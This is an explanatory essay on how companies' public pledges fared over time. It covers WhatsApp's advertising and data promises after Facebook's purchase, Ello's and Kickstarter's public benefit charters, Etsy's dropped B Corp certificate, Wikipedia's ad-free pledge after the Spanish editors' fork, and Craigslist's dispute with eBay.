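Facebook (2014) announced the purchase on February 19. It would pay $4 billion in cash and about $12 billion in its own shares, and grant WhatsApp's founders and employees another $3 billion in stock over four years. The number of shares was fixed and their price rose, so by October the deal was worth $21.8 billion (Mangalindan, 2014, *Guess what?*), more than 2,000 times WhatsApp's 2013 revenue. Facebook would eventually need far more income from the app than the fee had produced, and its existing business was advertising.

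Facebook gave Koum a seat on its board and said WhatsApp would continue to operate independently, but its announcement did not mention advertising. Koum made the promise to users in a post that Gadgets 360 reproduced. "Here's what will change for you, our users: nothing," he wrote, adding that they could count on "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication". Sequoia Capital wrote that Facebook had assured both founders that the app would remain free of advertising.

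Koum addressed the worries about data a month later, in WhatsApp's *Setting the record straight*. He had grown up in the Soviet Union, where his mother would not discuss some things by phone for fear that the KGB was listening. He listed information that WhatsApp had never collected, such as names, birthdays, home addresses and GPS locations, and wrote that "we really have no plans to change that". The list left out phone numbers, because WhatsApp did hold those, and the quoted statement covered only current plans. But Koum also wrote that the company's principles would not change and that it was irresponsible to speculate otherwise, so users had good reason to take the post as a promise.

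The founders also negotiated a clause to protect themselves. If Facebook undertook "additional monetization initiatives" such as advertising, Koum and Acton could leave and collect their remaining shares early, according to *Negotiation in the news*, an article from Harvard's Program on Negotiation based on Wall Street Journal reporting.

The clause did not forbid advertising and gave users no rights. It was also a weak deterrent, because Facebook would owe the founders the same shares anyway if they stayed until November 2018, and the clause would have no effect after that.

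According to Fortune (2019), Acton later told students at Stanford that in deciding whether to sell, he had to think about his fifty employees, his investors and his own minority stake. "I didn't have the full clout to say no," he said. That may explain why he sold, but not why the company assured users that nothing would change.

The Federal Trade Commission tried to hold both companies to WhatsApp's promises about data. Jessica Rich, the head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to them on April 10, 2014, before the purchase was complete. In a passage that the law firm Hunton quotes, she said WhatsApp had made "promises that exceed the protections currently promised to Facebook users" and would have to honour them under any owner. She warned that breaking them could violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices, and Facebook's 2011 privacy settlement.

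According to the FTC's notice, the letter said the companies needed users' affirmative consent before materially changing how they used data they had already collected. For data they collected later, Rich only recommended letting users opt out. The letter therefore made the promise harder to drop, but it also described how Facebook could do so. The notice did not mention the promise about advertising.

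### Data sharing begins

WhatsApp abolished the fee on January 18, 2016, when it had nearly a billion users. WhatsApp (2016) explained that many people had no debit or credit card and worried that they would lose touch with friends and family after their first year. It told users that it was not replacing the fee with third-party advertisements and that it would test tools that let businesses such as banks and airlines message their customers.

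The explanation is plausible, but the decision removed the only source of income that the founders had offered as an alternative to advertising. Around the same time, Facebook announced that it would stop increasing the number of advertisements in its news feed, which put pressure on the company to earn more from its other services.

On August 25, 2016, WhatsApp changed its terms and privacy policy for the first time in four years. It told users that connecting their phone numbers to Facebook's systems would let Facebook suggest friends and "show you more relevant ads". Facebook would also receive a device identifier, the time a person last used WhatsApp, and details such as the phone's operating system and screen resolution, according to Meyer (2016).

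None of this data was on Koum's 2014 list of things WhatsApp did not collect, so the company could say it had not contradicted the list. But sharing the data is much harder to reconcile with "Your data isn't even in the picture" or with the assurance that nothing would change. WhatsApp dropped its promise about data two and a half years after the sale was announced.

The wording of the promise about advertising also narrowed. In 2014 Koum ruled out any advertisements that interrupted people's communication. In January 2016 the company ruled out "third-party ads", and by August it ruled out only "third-party banner ads".

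Koum and Acton were still running WhatsApp at the time, and Koum sat on Facebook's board. According to *WhatsApp introduces ads, fulfilling a plan its cofounders hated* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), they had long resisted pressure to share more data. If so, they failed while they still held the positions that were supposed to protect WhatsApp's independence.

WhatsApp asked users to tap "Agree" to accept the new terms. It is debatable whether that counted as the affirmative consent the FTC had demanded. The privacy group EPIC (2016) cited the 2014 letter in a complaint to the commission.

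When Facebook sought approval for the purchase in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts automatically. The new terms of 2016 provided for linking them. The Commission investigated and found that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. On May 18, 2017, it announced a fine of €110 million, taking into account that Facebook had admitted the infringement and cooperated (European Commission, *Mergers*, 2017).

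The Commission fined Facebook for giving it wrong information, and could lawfully have done so even if WhatsApp had never promised its users anything. It let the purchase stand. Its 2014 approval did not depend on the founders' promises, because it had already considered what would happen if Facebook matched WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts or put advertisements on WhatsApp, and had concluded that neither would harm competition.

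In November 2016, before the fine, the company stopped sharing the data for advertising, at least in Europe, according to The Drum's *Facebook to pay €110m for 'misleading' EU over $19bn WhatsApp takeover* (2017).

### The founders leave

The next dispute was over advertising inside the app. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, wanted more revenue and pointed out that the photo app Instagram had introduced advertisements fairly successfully after Facebook bought it.

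Acton proposed charging for heavy use instead. Users would get a large number of free messages and then pay perhaps a tenth of a cent for each additional one, according to a TechCentral column by Parmy Olson. Sandberg said this would not scale. Acton told Forbes he replied, "You mean it won't make as much money".

WhatsApp was already processing 50 billion messages a day in early 2014, and charging for 5% of them at that rate would have raised about $900 million a year. But people might well have sent fewer messages once they had to pay, and users without bank cards would still have had trouble paying. Even at $900 million a year, Facebook would have needed more than two decades to recover what it had paid for the company.

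Acton resigned in September 2017 and forfeited shares worth about $850 million according to Fortune, or about $900 million according to the Wall Street Journal. He tried to use the early-vesting clause but dropped the attempt after Facebook threatened to fight him. No advertisements had yet appeared in WhatsApp, so Facebook had arguably not triggered the clause.

Koum announced his departure on April 30, 2018, and also planned to leave Facebook's board. Fortune's *WhatsApp Co-Founder Jan Koum Is Leaving Facebook* (2018) calculated that he could lose up to 5.8 million shares, then worth $997.5 million. He eventually gave up about $400 million, according to the Journal. The final instalment, due in November, was worth close to that amount, so he probably stayed employed long enough to collect the two before it.

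Both men were already billionaires, and Koum had sold about $8 billion of Facebook stock since 2015. Still, giving up so much stock is better evidence of their conviction than their blog posts. It did little for WhatsApp's users, because Facebook kept the shares and was rid of the two executives most opposed to advertising. "At the end of the day, I sold my company," Acton told Olson. He had put $50 million into a new foundation for Signal, a rival messaging app run as a nonprofit.

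### Advertisements in the Updates tab

On October 31, 2018, Chris Daniels, the Facebook executive who had taken over WhatsApp, confirmed that the app would show advertisements. They would appear in Status, a feature for photos, text and videos that disappear after 24 hours, and would be the company's "primary monetization mode" (Reints, 2018, *WhatsApp Will Show Ads via Its Status Feature, Monetizing the Free Service*). Daniels spoke six months after Koum's announcement and shortly before the founders' contracts were due to end, though the timing may be a coincidence.

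Facebook then took nearly seven years to carry out the plan. It shelved the advertisements in 2020 and revived them in 2023. Olson attributes the delay to the founders, whose views had shaped the company's culture, and to users who had grown used to an app without advertisements. Meta could also wait because it was earning some money from business messaging and from advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that open a WhatsApp chat.

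When WhatsApp changed its privacy terms in 2021 to add more features for messaging businesses, many users switched to Signal and Telegram. Unlike in 2016, WhatsApp already had a record of sharing their data, so it was probably harder to reassure them. India's competition authority later fined Meta about 2.1 billion rupees (roughly $25 million) over the 2021 terms. It also barred WhatsApp for five years from sharing data with Meta's other companies for advertising, but an appeals tribunal lifted that ban in November 2025 while upholding the fine.

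Meta introduced advertisements to WhatsApp on June 16, 2025. It put them among the Status posts in the app's Updates tab, which it said 1.5 billion people used every day, and let businesses pay to promote their channels there. Meta chooses the advertisements based on a user's country or city, the channels they follow and how they respond to other advertisements. For people who have linked their accounts, it also uses their responses to advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

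Meta's defence is that private chats remain free of advertisements. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that for people who only use WhatsApp to message friends and family, "nothing changes". This is accurate, and it fits the exact words of Koum's post on the day of the sale, since an advertisement in another tab does not interrupt a conversation. But the note on Koum's desk read "No Ads!", and Facebook had reportedly assured the founders that the whole app would stay free of advertisements. The technology writer Siegler noticed that the 2012 post against advertising was still on WhatsApp's blog when the advertisements appeared. It is fairest to say that Meta narrowed the promise from the whole app to the chats.

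### Why encryption lasted

Counting from the announcement of the sale, the three promises had very different lifespans.

| Promise | First clear departure | Time since the sale | Outcome by the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No use of WhatsApp data for Facebook's advertising | New terms, August 25, 2016 | 2 years 6 months | Dropped |
| No advertisements | Updates tab, June 16, 2025 | Almost 11 years 4 months | Narrowed to private chats |
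| Private messages | None | Nearly 13 years so far | Kept and strengthened |

WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption in 2016, under Facebook's ownership. The sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the recipient's phone holds the key to unscramble it, so WhatsApp cannot read what it delivers. Before the sale, users had to trust the company to delete their messages without reading them, and encryption removed much of the need for that trust.

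The encryption promise probably survived mainly because it cost Facebook little advertising revenue. Encryption hides the content of messages, but a company can still know a user's phone number, device and hours of activity, the kind of data Facebook began taking in August 2016. WhatsApp announced the sharing in a post that also explained the encryption and assured users that neither WhatsApp nor Facebook could read their messages. The advertisements of 2025 do not depend on reading messages either. Keeping this promise made the other two easier to abandon, because Meta could say each time that people's conversations were still private.

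Encryption is also harder to withdraw than a promise published on a website. WhatsApp uses technology that the developers of Signal released as open source (Fortune, 2018), and outside experts know how it is supposed to work. To remove it, Meta would have to change the software on billions of phones, and researchers who examine the app would probably notice. Users who cared could move to Signal, which uses the same technology and carries no advertising. Privacy is also a selling point for WhatsApp, so Meta's commercial interests have mostly matched its users' wishes on this promise.

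### Whether the fines exceeded the gain

Regulators penalized Meta only lightly for its conduct around these promises. The Commission's €110 million fine was about half of one percent of the price of WhatsApp. It came to eleven cents for each of the billion people who used the app in 2016, or about a ninth of the old annual fee.

In 2021, Ireland's privacy regulator imposed a larger fine of €225 million for failing to tell people clearly how WhatsApp handled their data and what it shared with Facebook's other companies. WhatsApp challenged that fine in court. Together with the Indian one, these penalties total roughly €360 million, or only about 36 cents for each of a billion users. They span most of a decade, and none was for showing advertisements.

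Meta has not published how much the WhatsApp data added to its advertising income, so nobody outside the company can make the full calculation. But Meta is one of the world's largest advertising businesses, and it almost certainly earned the extra 36 cents per user over several years needed to cover the fines. Losing users to other apps and holding back advertisements for years may well have cost Meta more than the fines did.

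The most serious legal threat was an antitrust suit unrelated to the promises. In December 2020 the FTC sued over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, arguing that the company had used them to maintain an illegal monopoly. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025. He found that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube, and that the FTC had not proved that Meta currently held a monopoly, whatever its position when it made the purchases, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains.

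WhatsApp's founders took the largest identifiable financial losses over its promises. Acton and Koum together gave up about $1.3 billion in shares, roughly ten times the Commission's fine.

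## Ello, Etsy and Kickstarter: ethical aims written into company law

WhatsApp's founders made their advertising promise in blog posts, which did not bind Facebook when it bought the company. In October 2014, eight months after Facebook announced the purchase, a small social network called Ello wrote a similar promise into its charter as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Directors of a PBC, a Delaware corporate form that some frontier AI labs now use, must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The online marketplace Etsy relied on a private certificate instead, and gave it up within three years of going public. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter became a PBC in 2015 and has never gone public. Ello apparently never broke its promise, but the service closed in 2023 and its members lost their work.

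### Ello bans its own advertising

Paul Budnitz, a toy designer and entrepreneur, started Ello with six other artists and programmers. MetaFilter's *Ello?* (2024) reprints their manifesto, which told readers that advertisers owned their social network and ended, "You are not a product." Ello had 90 users on August 7, 2014. By late October it had more than a million, with about three million on a waiting list, according to The New York Times (2014). Many had left Facebook because it was making people use their legal names.

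Some early admirers believed that Ello had taken no venture capital, which comes from funds that buy stakes in young companies and expect to sell them at a large profit. Wordyard's *Remove blindfold before embarking to utopia* (2014) quotes one of them, Quinn Norton, who called avoiding such money an "unwavering requirement" if Ello was to keep its principles. Andy Baio, a former chief technology officer of Kickstarter, then pointed out that Ello had already accepted seed money. FreshTracks Capital, a Vermont fund, had invested $435,000 early in 2014. Ello replied that its seven founders held a majority stake and controlled the company.

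On October 23 Ello announced that it had become a PBC and had raised another $5.5 million, from FreshTracks and two Colorado funds. According to the company's summary of its new charter, reported by Roberts (2014) in *Ello is starting to look more like a business*, Ello must never make money from selling advertisements or user data, and anyone who bought Ello would have to comply too. Budnitz told The New York Times that "no investor can force us to take a really good financial deal" if it meant taking advertising.

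Budnitz described the charter differently to Roberts. He said that PBC status let Ello "embed a cause in our charter" that the company had to consider "on par with making money". That is a much weaker commitment than a ban. A board that only had to weigh freedom from advertising against profit could accept advertisements when it was running out of cash, and argue that a site with some advertising served users better than no site. Under a ban, it would first have to change the charter. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Ello made it illegal for it to sell ads* quotes a sentence that reads like a ban, that Ello "will never show ads or sell user data", but no court ever had to decide whether the charter contained one.

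An ordinary Delaware company could have put the same sentence in its charter. PBC status mainly added protection for directors who wanted to obey it. Directors of ordinary companies have less room to put a social aim ahead of profit, as a 2010 court case involving Craigslist's controlling shareholders showed. MTTLR, a law review's blog, questioned whether sparing people advertisements was the same kind of public benefit as the clothing company Patagonia's environmental work, and suggested that "mission" corporation might be a better name for companies like Ello. But it called the form a useful way to keep investors from interfering.

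### How a benefit clause is adopted, removed and enforced

The founders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) write its purpose into the charter when they form the company. Under the Delaware Code, the charter must name at least one specific public benefit and state in its heading that the company is a PBC. The benefit can be almost any positive effect, including an artistic or cultural one, on people other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. An existing company adds or removes a benefit by amending its charter.

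When Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, it set special voting requirements for companies adopting or dropping that status. It has since reduced both to the level for an ordinary amendment.

| Period | Vote needed to become a PBC | Vote needed to remove the benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2013 to July 2015 | 90% of every class of shares | Two-thirds of every class of shares |
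| August 2015 to July 2020 | Two-thirds of the voting shares | Two-thirds of the voting shares |
| Since July 2020 | A majority of the voting shares | A majority of the voting shares |

The 2020 change was meant to attract more companies, and it made PBC status easier both to adopt and to give up. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) notes that it ended appraisal rights for shareholders when a company enters or leaves PBC status. Those rights had let shareholders who opposed the switch demand that the company buy their shares at a price set by a court.

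Days after Ello's announcement, Bennett Haselton, who is not a lawyer, pointed out in *Can Ello Legally Promise To Remain Ad-Free?* that two-thirds of the shareholders could remove the clause. He reckoned that the charter had raised the shareholder vote required from 51% to 67%. The charter did more than that, because managers can usually change a website policy without asking shareholders.

The claim that Ello's charter would bind any buyer was much weaker than it sounded. A buyer who acquires all of a company's shares takes on its charter but also gains every vote needed to amend it, so neither a two-thirds rule nor a 90% rule can restrain that buyer. A buyer could also acquire the website, brand and user accounts without buying the company, and the charter would then bind only the seller. Ello's charter might have made such a sale improper, but the right to object would have belonged to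 the shareholders, who stood to receive the money.

Under the Delaware Code, a PBC's directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, so a user who joined Ello because of the ban on advertising could not sue its directors for failing to balance that benefit properly against profit. A PBC must report on its progress at least every two years, but only to shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require it to publish the report.

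Shareholders can sue over the balance only if together they hold at least 2% of the company's shares or, in a company listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In a listed company worth $10 billion, 2% is worth $200 million, so the $2 million limit applies and a fairly small investment fund could sue. Shareholders in a private company like Ello need the full 2%. In 2019 the threshold applied to derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, but it now applies to any suit over the balance.

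Even a much larger holding may not be enough to win. The shareholders who lost the July 2026 case over control of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, held nearly 30% of its common stock. The company needed cash urgently, and a committee of its directors approved a loan that let two existing lenders convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in its last funding round. Groups owning more than half of the stock had asked for a vote on the deal, but the company never held one.

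The shareholders argued that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better offer. Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, answered that this concerned only the shareholders' financial interests, one of the three interests that a PBC's directors must balance. The shareholders had not claimed in their complaint that the committee failed to inform itself about the other two. The judge also noted that they had not asked to inspect the company's records before suing, though they could have. This leaves a gap in enforcement, because only shareholders can sue over the balance, and to win they may have to show that directors ignored other people's interests. Shareholders who bought their stock to make money have little reason to bring such a case when neglecting those people is profitable.

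Haselton suggested instead that Ello sign a contract with its users, promising to pay each of them $1,000 if it ever ran advertisements. With a million users, breaking the promise would have cost $1 billion, and no shareholder vote could have cancelled the debt. One reader replied that a court might refuse to enforce the payment because it was far larger than the harm advertisements would do. Another suggested that users' permission for Ello to display their posts should end if the company changed its charter, unless they agreed to renew it. That might have deterred Ello, because advertisers would have little use for an empty network. It would also have frightened investors, and Ello did not adopt either idea.

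### From the charter to the shutdown

Ello planned to support itself by selling small extra features for a dollar or two each. Budnitz said users had already suggested thousands of features they would pay for. But most of the newcomers soon left, and The Next Web's *Remember Ello?* (2017) reported about 400,000 monthly users. If each had bought one two-dollar feature, Ello would have received $800,000, about a seventh of what it raised in October 2014.

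By then Budnitz had left, and Ello had become a network where artists displayed their work, partly to attract advertising agencies. Talenthouse, which matched artists with commissions from well-known brands, bought Ello in 2018 for an undisclosed price. According to Neocha's *A Global Artist Network*, Talenthouse opened its commissions to Ello's members. In December 2019 the owners merged Ello and Talenthouse with a similar business, Zooppa. The new parent company, TLNT Holdings, promised to cut through "the white noise of advertising" by having brands and artists work together.

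Whether this broke the charter depends on what counts as an advertisement. *Using Ello*, an undated post on the blog of the web-hosting company GreenGeeks, says that Ello still took no paid advertising. It also says that companies such as Disney, Netflix and the vodka maker Absolut posted "creative briefs" on the site, inviting artists to submit work and paying those they chose, typically up to about $2,000. Other sponsors bought members' art to give away as prizes or paid for an issue of Ello's printed magazine.

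A brief is a job offer, and many artists presumably wanted to see it. But a vodka brand that posts one is also asking thousands of people to spend time thinking about its product, most of them for no pay. Haselton had warned in 2014 that the charter did not define advertising and that Ello might sell features that amounted to it. The briefs came close to that, and the sponsored magazine came closer. Even so, Ello seems to have kept conventional advertising off the site, and members could tell who was behind each brief.

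There is no public report that Ello's owners amended the clause, placed conventional advertisements or sold user data. That is weaker evidence than a copy of the final charter would be, because a private company can amend its charter without announcing it. The owners also had little reason to change or break the clause, because it allowed the business they wanted to run, which was selling brands access to artists.

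Ello ended because its parent, Talenthouse, ran out of money. By February 2023 artists were complaining that Talenthouse had not paid them for their work. In April creditors asked a British court to close the company, which was understood to have laid off most of its staff, according to *Creative tech firm Talenthouse is close to failure as debts mount*, a report reposted by Jagonews24. Music Business Worldwide's *Having raised $80m to date, creator agency Talenthouse alerts investors* (2023) reported that the company then told shareholders it was in a "critical financial situation". In June Ello's servers began returning errors. Baio wrote that nine years of members' posts, artworks and songs became inaccessible, apparently for good.

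Ello never promised to let members take their work with them. Archive Team's *Ello*, a page by volunteers who try to save websites before they close, records that the site had no export tool in October 2014. An Ello developer said then that the company might charge for one, and that a dollar or two "seems far from hostile". The volunteers now list the site's contents as lost. Ello closed without any known breach of its pledge not to advertise, but members who trusted the pledge were still worse off than if the company had run advertisements and stayed open, or had given them notice and a way to download their work.

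### Whether venture funding settled the outcome

Baio blames the seed money. Reece (2024) quotes him recalling his worry that Ello's values were no longer fully aligned with its community because "they were aligned with their investors". He thought the company, under enough pressure, would do something that neither its members nor its original founders wanted. He told MetaFilter's readers that the founders' decision had produced "a predictable outcome", which no manifesto or corporate restriction could change.

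A venture fund has to return money to its own investors after some years, so it needs the companies it backs to go public or find a buyer. A comfortable small business that does neither is a poor result for the fund, however much its users like it. Ello's charter forbade advertising, but it did not forbid a sale to an owner who accepted its terms. *The Quiet Death of Ello's Big Dreams* adds that investors can often remove a chief executive, and that a buyer can always reverse the founders' good intentions unless something forces the network to stay open.

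A MetaFilter commenter who had worked for the founders' other businesses replied that venture money was "the only reason there was ever a Ello in the first place". Ello had to pay for servers and programmers before it had anything to sell, and no one has described another source of funds it could have used. A second commenter thought Ello had failed in the same way as most consumer websites, whether or not they take venture funding. It had an idea, could not turn it into a business in time, and left its creditors to sell what remained.

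Both sides have a point, but Baio claims too much in calling the outcome settled. The investors did not force Ello to run advertisements, which was the fear in 2014. Ello's main problem was that it had given up a social network's usual income and the replacement earned too little. Without investors, Ello would have had the same problem and less time to solve it. It might have survived by staying small, as some community websites do, but then it could not have admitted a million people in three months. Baio is more convincing about the sale. Once outside investors needed to sell, Ello was likely to end up with an owner its members had not chosen.

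### Etsy gives up its certificate

Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, was an ordinary Delaware corporation certified by B Lab, a nonprofit. B Lab assesses how companies treat their workers, customers, communities and the environment, and lets those that score well enough call themselves B Corps. People easily confuse B Corps with PBCs. Delaware lets any company become a PBC if it writes a benefit into its charter, and does not inspect how the company behaves. B Lab's certificate is private and does not by itself change what directors owe to shareholders.

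B Lab required certified companies to adopt a suitable legal form where the law offered one. Etsy was certified in 2012, before Delaware offered public benefit corporation (PBC) status, so it had until 2017 to convert.

Etsy went public in April 2015 at $16 a share and closed its first day at $30. Two years later the share price was below $16. Black-and-White Capital, a hedge fund that owned about 2% of Etsy, publicly called for lower costs and said the board should consider selling the company. On May 2, 2017, Etsy announced that Josh Silverman, one of its directors, would replace Chad Dickerson as chief executive, and that it was cutting 80 jobs. Further cuts in June brought the total to more than a fifth of the staff.

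At the end of November Etsy said it would give up the certificate. To keep it, the company would have had to become a PBC, which required approval from holders of two-thirds of its voting shares. Etsy called the process complicated and untested for a company that was already listed. No listed company had yet converted, although the education company Laureate had floated as a PBC that February. In 2021, after Delaware had lowered the required vote to a majority, the software company Veeva became the first listed company to convert, with overwhelming support from its shareholders.

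The hedge fund was only partly responsible for Etsy losing its certification. Under Dickerson, who was more sympathetic to B Lab's aims than the investors were, Etsy went two years after its flotation without asking shareholders to approve the change. Silverman's board did not ask them either, so nobody knows whether they would have refused. Before the flotation, a far smaller group of investors could have approved the change, and anyone buying shares afterwards would have known about it.

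Etsy still did some of what the certificate had rewarded. In 2019, for example, it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from its sellers' deliveries. But managers chose that policy and could end it. B Lab's only sanction was to withdraw its label, which had little force once Etsy decided it could do without it. The commitment to B Lab's standards therefore counts as dropped.

### Kickstarter's longer charter

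Kickstarter, which helps people raise money from the public for creative projects, became a public benefit corporation in September 2015, while it was still private. Its co-founder Yancey Strickler, who was chief executive until 2017, says it was one of the first companies to do so. More than 99% of its shareholders voted in favour, and the founders said they did not want to sell or float the company.

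In its new charter, Kickstarter committed never to sell user data to third parties, not to use legal loopholes to reduce its taxes, and to lobby only for policies that fitted its mission. It also pledged to give 5% of its after-tax profit each year to arts education and to organisations fighting inequality.

These promises were easier to keep than Ello's because Kickstarter had charged successful projects a 5% fee from the start and did not need to sell data or advertisements to survive. The donation falls when profits fall, and the company owes nothing in a year without profit. Kickstarter also paid its shareholders a dividend in 2016, which gave investors some return without a sale. These arrangements removed much of the pressure that usually breaks a pledge, so Kickstarter's record is a less demanding test of the charter.

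Kickstarter's charter did not prevent a change among its shareholders. Fortune reported in 2024 that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz had led a $100 million investment in the company in 2021, shortly before Kickstarter announced that it would rebuild its service on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Many creators who raised money on Kickstarter objected. They had no power over the charter but could take their projects elsewhere, and the company later gave up the plan.

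By 2026 there was no public sign that Kickstarter had removed any of the commitments or sold user data. The pledge can be classed as kept, though less confidently than WhatsApp's promise of private messages, because checking how a private company manages its taxes or calculates a donation requires access to its accounts.

Strickler has since worked on a legal form that deals with ownership as well as purpose. In June 2026 Colorado passed a law creating the Artist Corporation, available from early 2027. Artists must own and control at least 51% of such a company, however much outsiders invest. Under such a rule, Ello's founders could not have sold the whole network to a company run by anyone else unless Ello first gave up its status as an Artist Corporation. Strickler acknowledges that a good lawyer could already build most of this into an ordinary company. The law also returns ownership of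 creative work to the artists if the company dissolves. That would not have helped Ello's members much, because many of them lost access to the files rather than ownership of the work.

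## Wikipedia, Craigslist and Mozilla: pledges under owners who do not seek maximum profit

Venture investors needed Ello to find a buyer, and a hedge fund pressed Etsy to cut costs. Wikipedia, Craigslist and Mozilla have faced much less such pressure. A nonprofit foundation runs Wikipedia, and another owns the company that makes Mozilla's web browser, Firefox. Two shareholders who did not seek to maximize profit controlled Craigslist, the classified-advertising site. Wikipedia and Craigslist have stayed free of outside advertising for more than twenty years. In 2025, however, Mozilla withdrew its promise never to sell Firefox users' personal data, at a time when it still depended on one customer for most of its income.

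### The Spanish editors leave Wikipedia

Wikipedia began in 2001 as a project of Bomis, Jimmy Wales's for-profit internet company. Bomis owned the servers, and the web address ended in .com. Volunteers wrote the articles, and Larry Sanger, whom Bomis had hired, oversaw the work. In early 2002 Sanger mentioned in passing that Bomis "might well start selling ads" on the site within a few months, which could pay for his future work on it.

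Enyedy and Tkacz (2011), in *‘Good luck with your WikiPAIDia’*, give the Spanish editors' side of what happened next. Edgar Enyedy, who worked on the Spanish Wikipedia eight to twelve hours a day, had asked himself, "Why are we working for a dot-com?" He asked Wales for a public commitment that there would be no advertising, and he says Wales made one only after the Spanish editors had left. Advertising was the last of several grievances. The Spanish site ran on outdated software, Bomis refused its editors access to the server, and the editors felt that Sanger and Wales wanted them to translate English articles instead of writing their own.

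Wikipedia published its articles under a licence that let anyone copy, change and republish them, as long as the new version carried the same licence. The editors therefore did not need permission to create a fork. But Bomis had not kept the downloadable copy of the database up to date, so the editors moved their articles across one at a time. Enyedy spent a week getting the software to run on a spare computer, and a colleague arranged hosting at the University of Seville. They called the result Enciclopedia Libre Universal.

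Before the split, the Spanish Wikipedia relied on 20 to 25 daily contributors and about 30 occasional ones. It stalled for at least a year afterward, then recovered and overtook the fork within about two years of the split. By 2011 it had almost 700,000 articles, while the fork had about 45,000. Enyedy himself considers the fork a failure as a long-term project.

### Why contributors' threat to leave is credible

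Users of most services can leave but have to abandon what they built there. People who left WhatsApp lost touch with anyone who stayed, and Ello's members lost their files when it closed. Wikipedia editors can take a copy of every article with them. The site's operator cannot withdraw the licence or charge for the copy, and it loses the departing editors' unpaid work, which helps keep the original accurate. Programmers can likewise copy the existing version of open-source software and keep developing it when its owner changes the licence for later versions.

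The Spanish fork also shows that departing editors can do damage without replacing the original site. Wikipedia kept its place but lost a year of growth in one of the world's most widely spoken languages, and Bomis had to worry that editors in other languages would also leave. If Bomis had sold advertisements, it might have been selling them on a site that was losing its authors.

Enyedy says that Wales learned from the fork to update the database, make the software easy to obtain, move to a .org address, set up a foundation and rule out advertising. The first two changes made it easier for contributors to use their right to leave and start another fork, so Wikipedia had more to lose by breaking its promise not to run advertising.

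Enyedy probably gives the fork too much credit. He led it, he was recalling events from nine years earlier, and Wales may have had other reasons for each change. Even who had wanted advertising is disputed. *In the news* (2011), from Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, reported that the interview had set off an argument between Sanger and Wales about the project's early stance on advertising. But the order of events supports part of Enyedy's account. He recalled that Wales had always said a foundation would be very difficult to set up, then wrote after the split that there would be one, with a place on it for Enyedy.

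The threat of editors leaving over advertising has changed since 2002. A new fork could copy millions of articles in a day, but it would start without Wikipedia's readers, and most editors want readers. If many editors left now, it would probably be more like a strike than the start of a rival site. That could still do a lot of harm, because an encyclopedia that nobody corrects soon fills with errors and vandalism.

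### Donations and paid access

Wales established the nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation in June 2003 to run Wikipedia. The foundation has no shareholders, so nobody can profit by selling it, and it must spend any surplus on its mission. This protects the pledge from a change of control like WhatsApp's. But American charities may sell advertisements, and the foundation's board could decide that it needed the money.

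Wikipedia still carries no advertising, and so far the Wikimedia Foundation has not needed any. It took in about $185 million in the year to June 2024, mostly from millions of small donations. The foundation has kept its pledge, which has meant giving up a lot of advertising revenue, because few websites have a larger audience.

Growth does put pressure on the foundation. It asks for donations through large banners on Wikipedia, which some readers find as intrusive as advertisements. Enyedy complained that volunteers' unpaid work had produced a "large, money-centred organisation" that asked for more each year. In a bad year, a foundation with a big payroll has more reason to consider advertising than the handful of people who ran the site in 2003 had.

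Since 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation has also sold fast, reliable feeds of Wikipedia's content to businesses that use it in bulk, through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. Google became a paying customer in 2022, and by January 2026 Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were customers too. The articles remain free for anyone to copy, so these companies are paying for speed and support. The service doesn't conflict with the foundation's promise about advertising, and it brings in only a small part of its income. If a few technology companies supplied most of that income, the foundation would depend on them much as Mozilla depends on Google.

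### Craigslist refuses to earn more

Craigslist had shareholders, but two of them controlled it and did not want it to earn as much as it could. Craig Newmark started it in 1995 as an email list of events in San Francisco. By 2010 it was the most-used classifieds site in the United States, with about 34 employees in a Victorian house. Nearly all listings were free. The company charged only for job advertisements in some cities and apartment listings in New York, and it sold no advertising space to third parties. Chandler (2010), the judge in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster*, describes the business in detail because he had to decide how far the law protected this way of running the company.

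In 2002 Craigslist's third shareholder, Phillip Knowlton, started demanding that the company charge for more of its site. Newmark and James Buckmaster, the chief executive, resisted. Knowlton's lawyer then sent them a list of alternatives, one of which, labelled "non-friendly persuasion", was to sell Knowlton's shares to a competitor. The auction company eBay bought the shares in August 2004 for $32 million, of which Knowlton received half and Newmark and Buckmaster $8 million each. Afterwards Newmark owned 42.6% of Craigslist, Buckmaster 29% and eBay 28.4%.

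eBay saw "tremendous untapped monetization potential" in Craigslist and hoped to buy the rest. Newmark and Buckmaster ignored most of its suggestions. They had a majority of the shares between them and had agreed in writing to vote each other onto the three-person board, so eBay could only try to persuade them. On June 29, 2007, it launched a competing site, Kijiji, in the United States. Its agreement with the other two shareholders allowed this, but eBay gave up its veto over some of Craigslist's decisions by doing so.

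On January 1, 2008, Newmark and Buckmaster took three steps against eBay.

| Measure | Effect on eBay | Ruling, September 9, 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rights plan, or "poison pill", which threatens to dilute the stake of anyone who builds up a large holding | It could not buy more shares or sell its whole stake to one buyer | Struck down |
| One new share for every five on which a shareholder let Craigslist match any outside offer | It declined, and its stake fell from 28.4% to 24.9% | Struck down |
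| A staggered board, with one of the three seats up for election at a time | It could no longer be sure of electing a director | Upheld |

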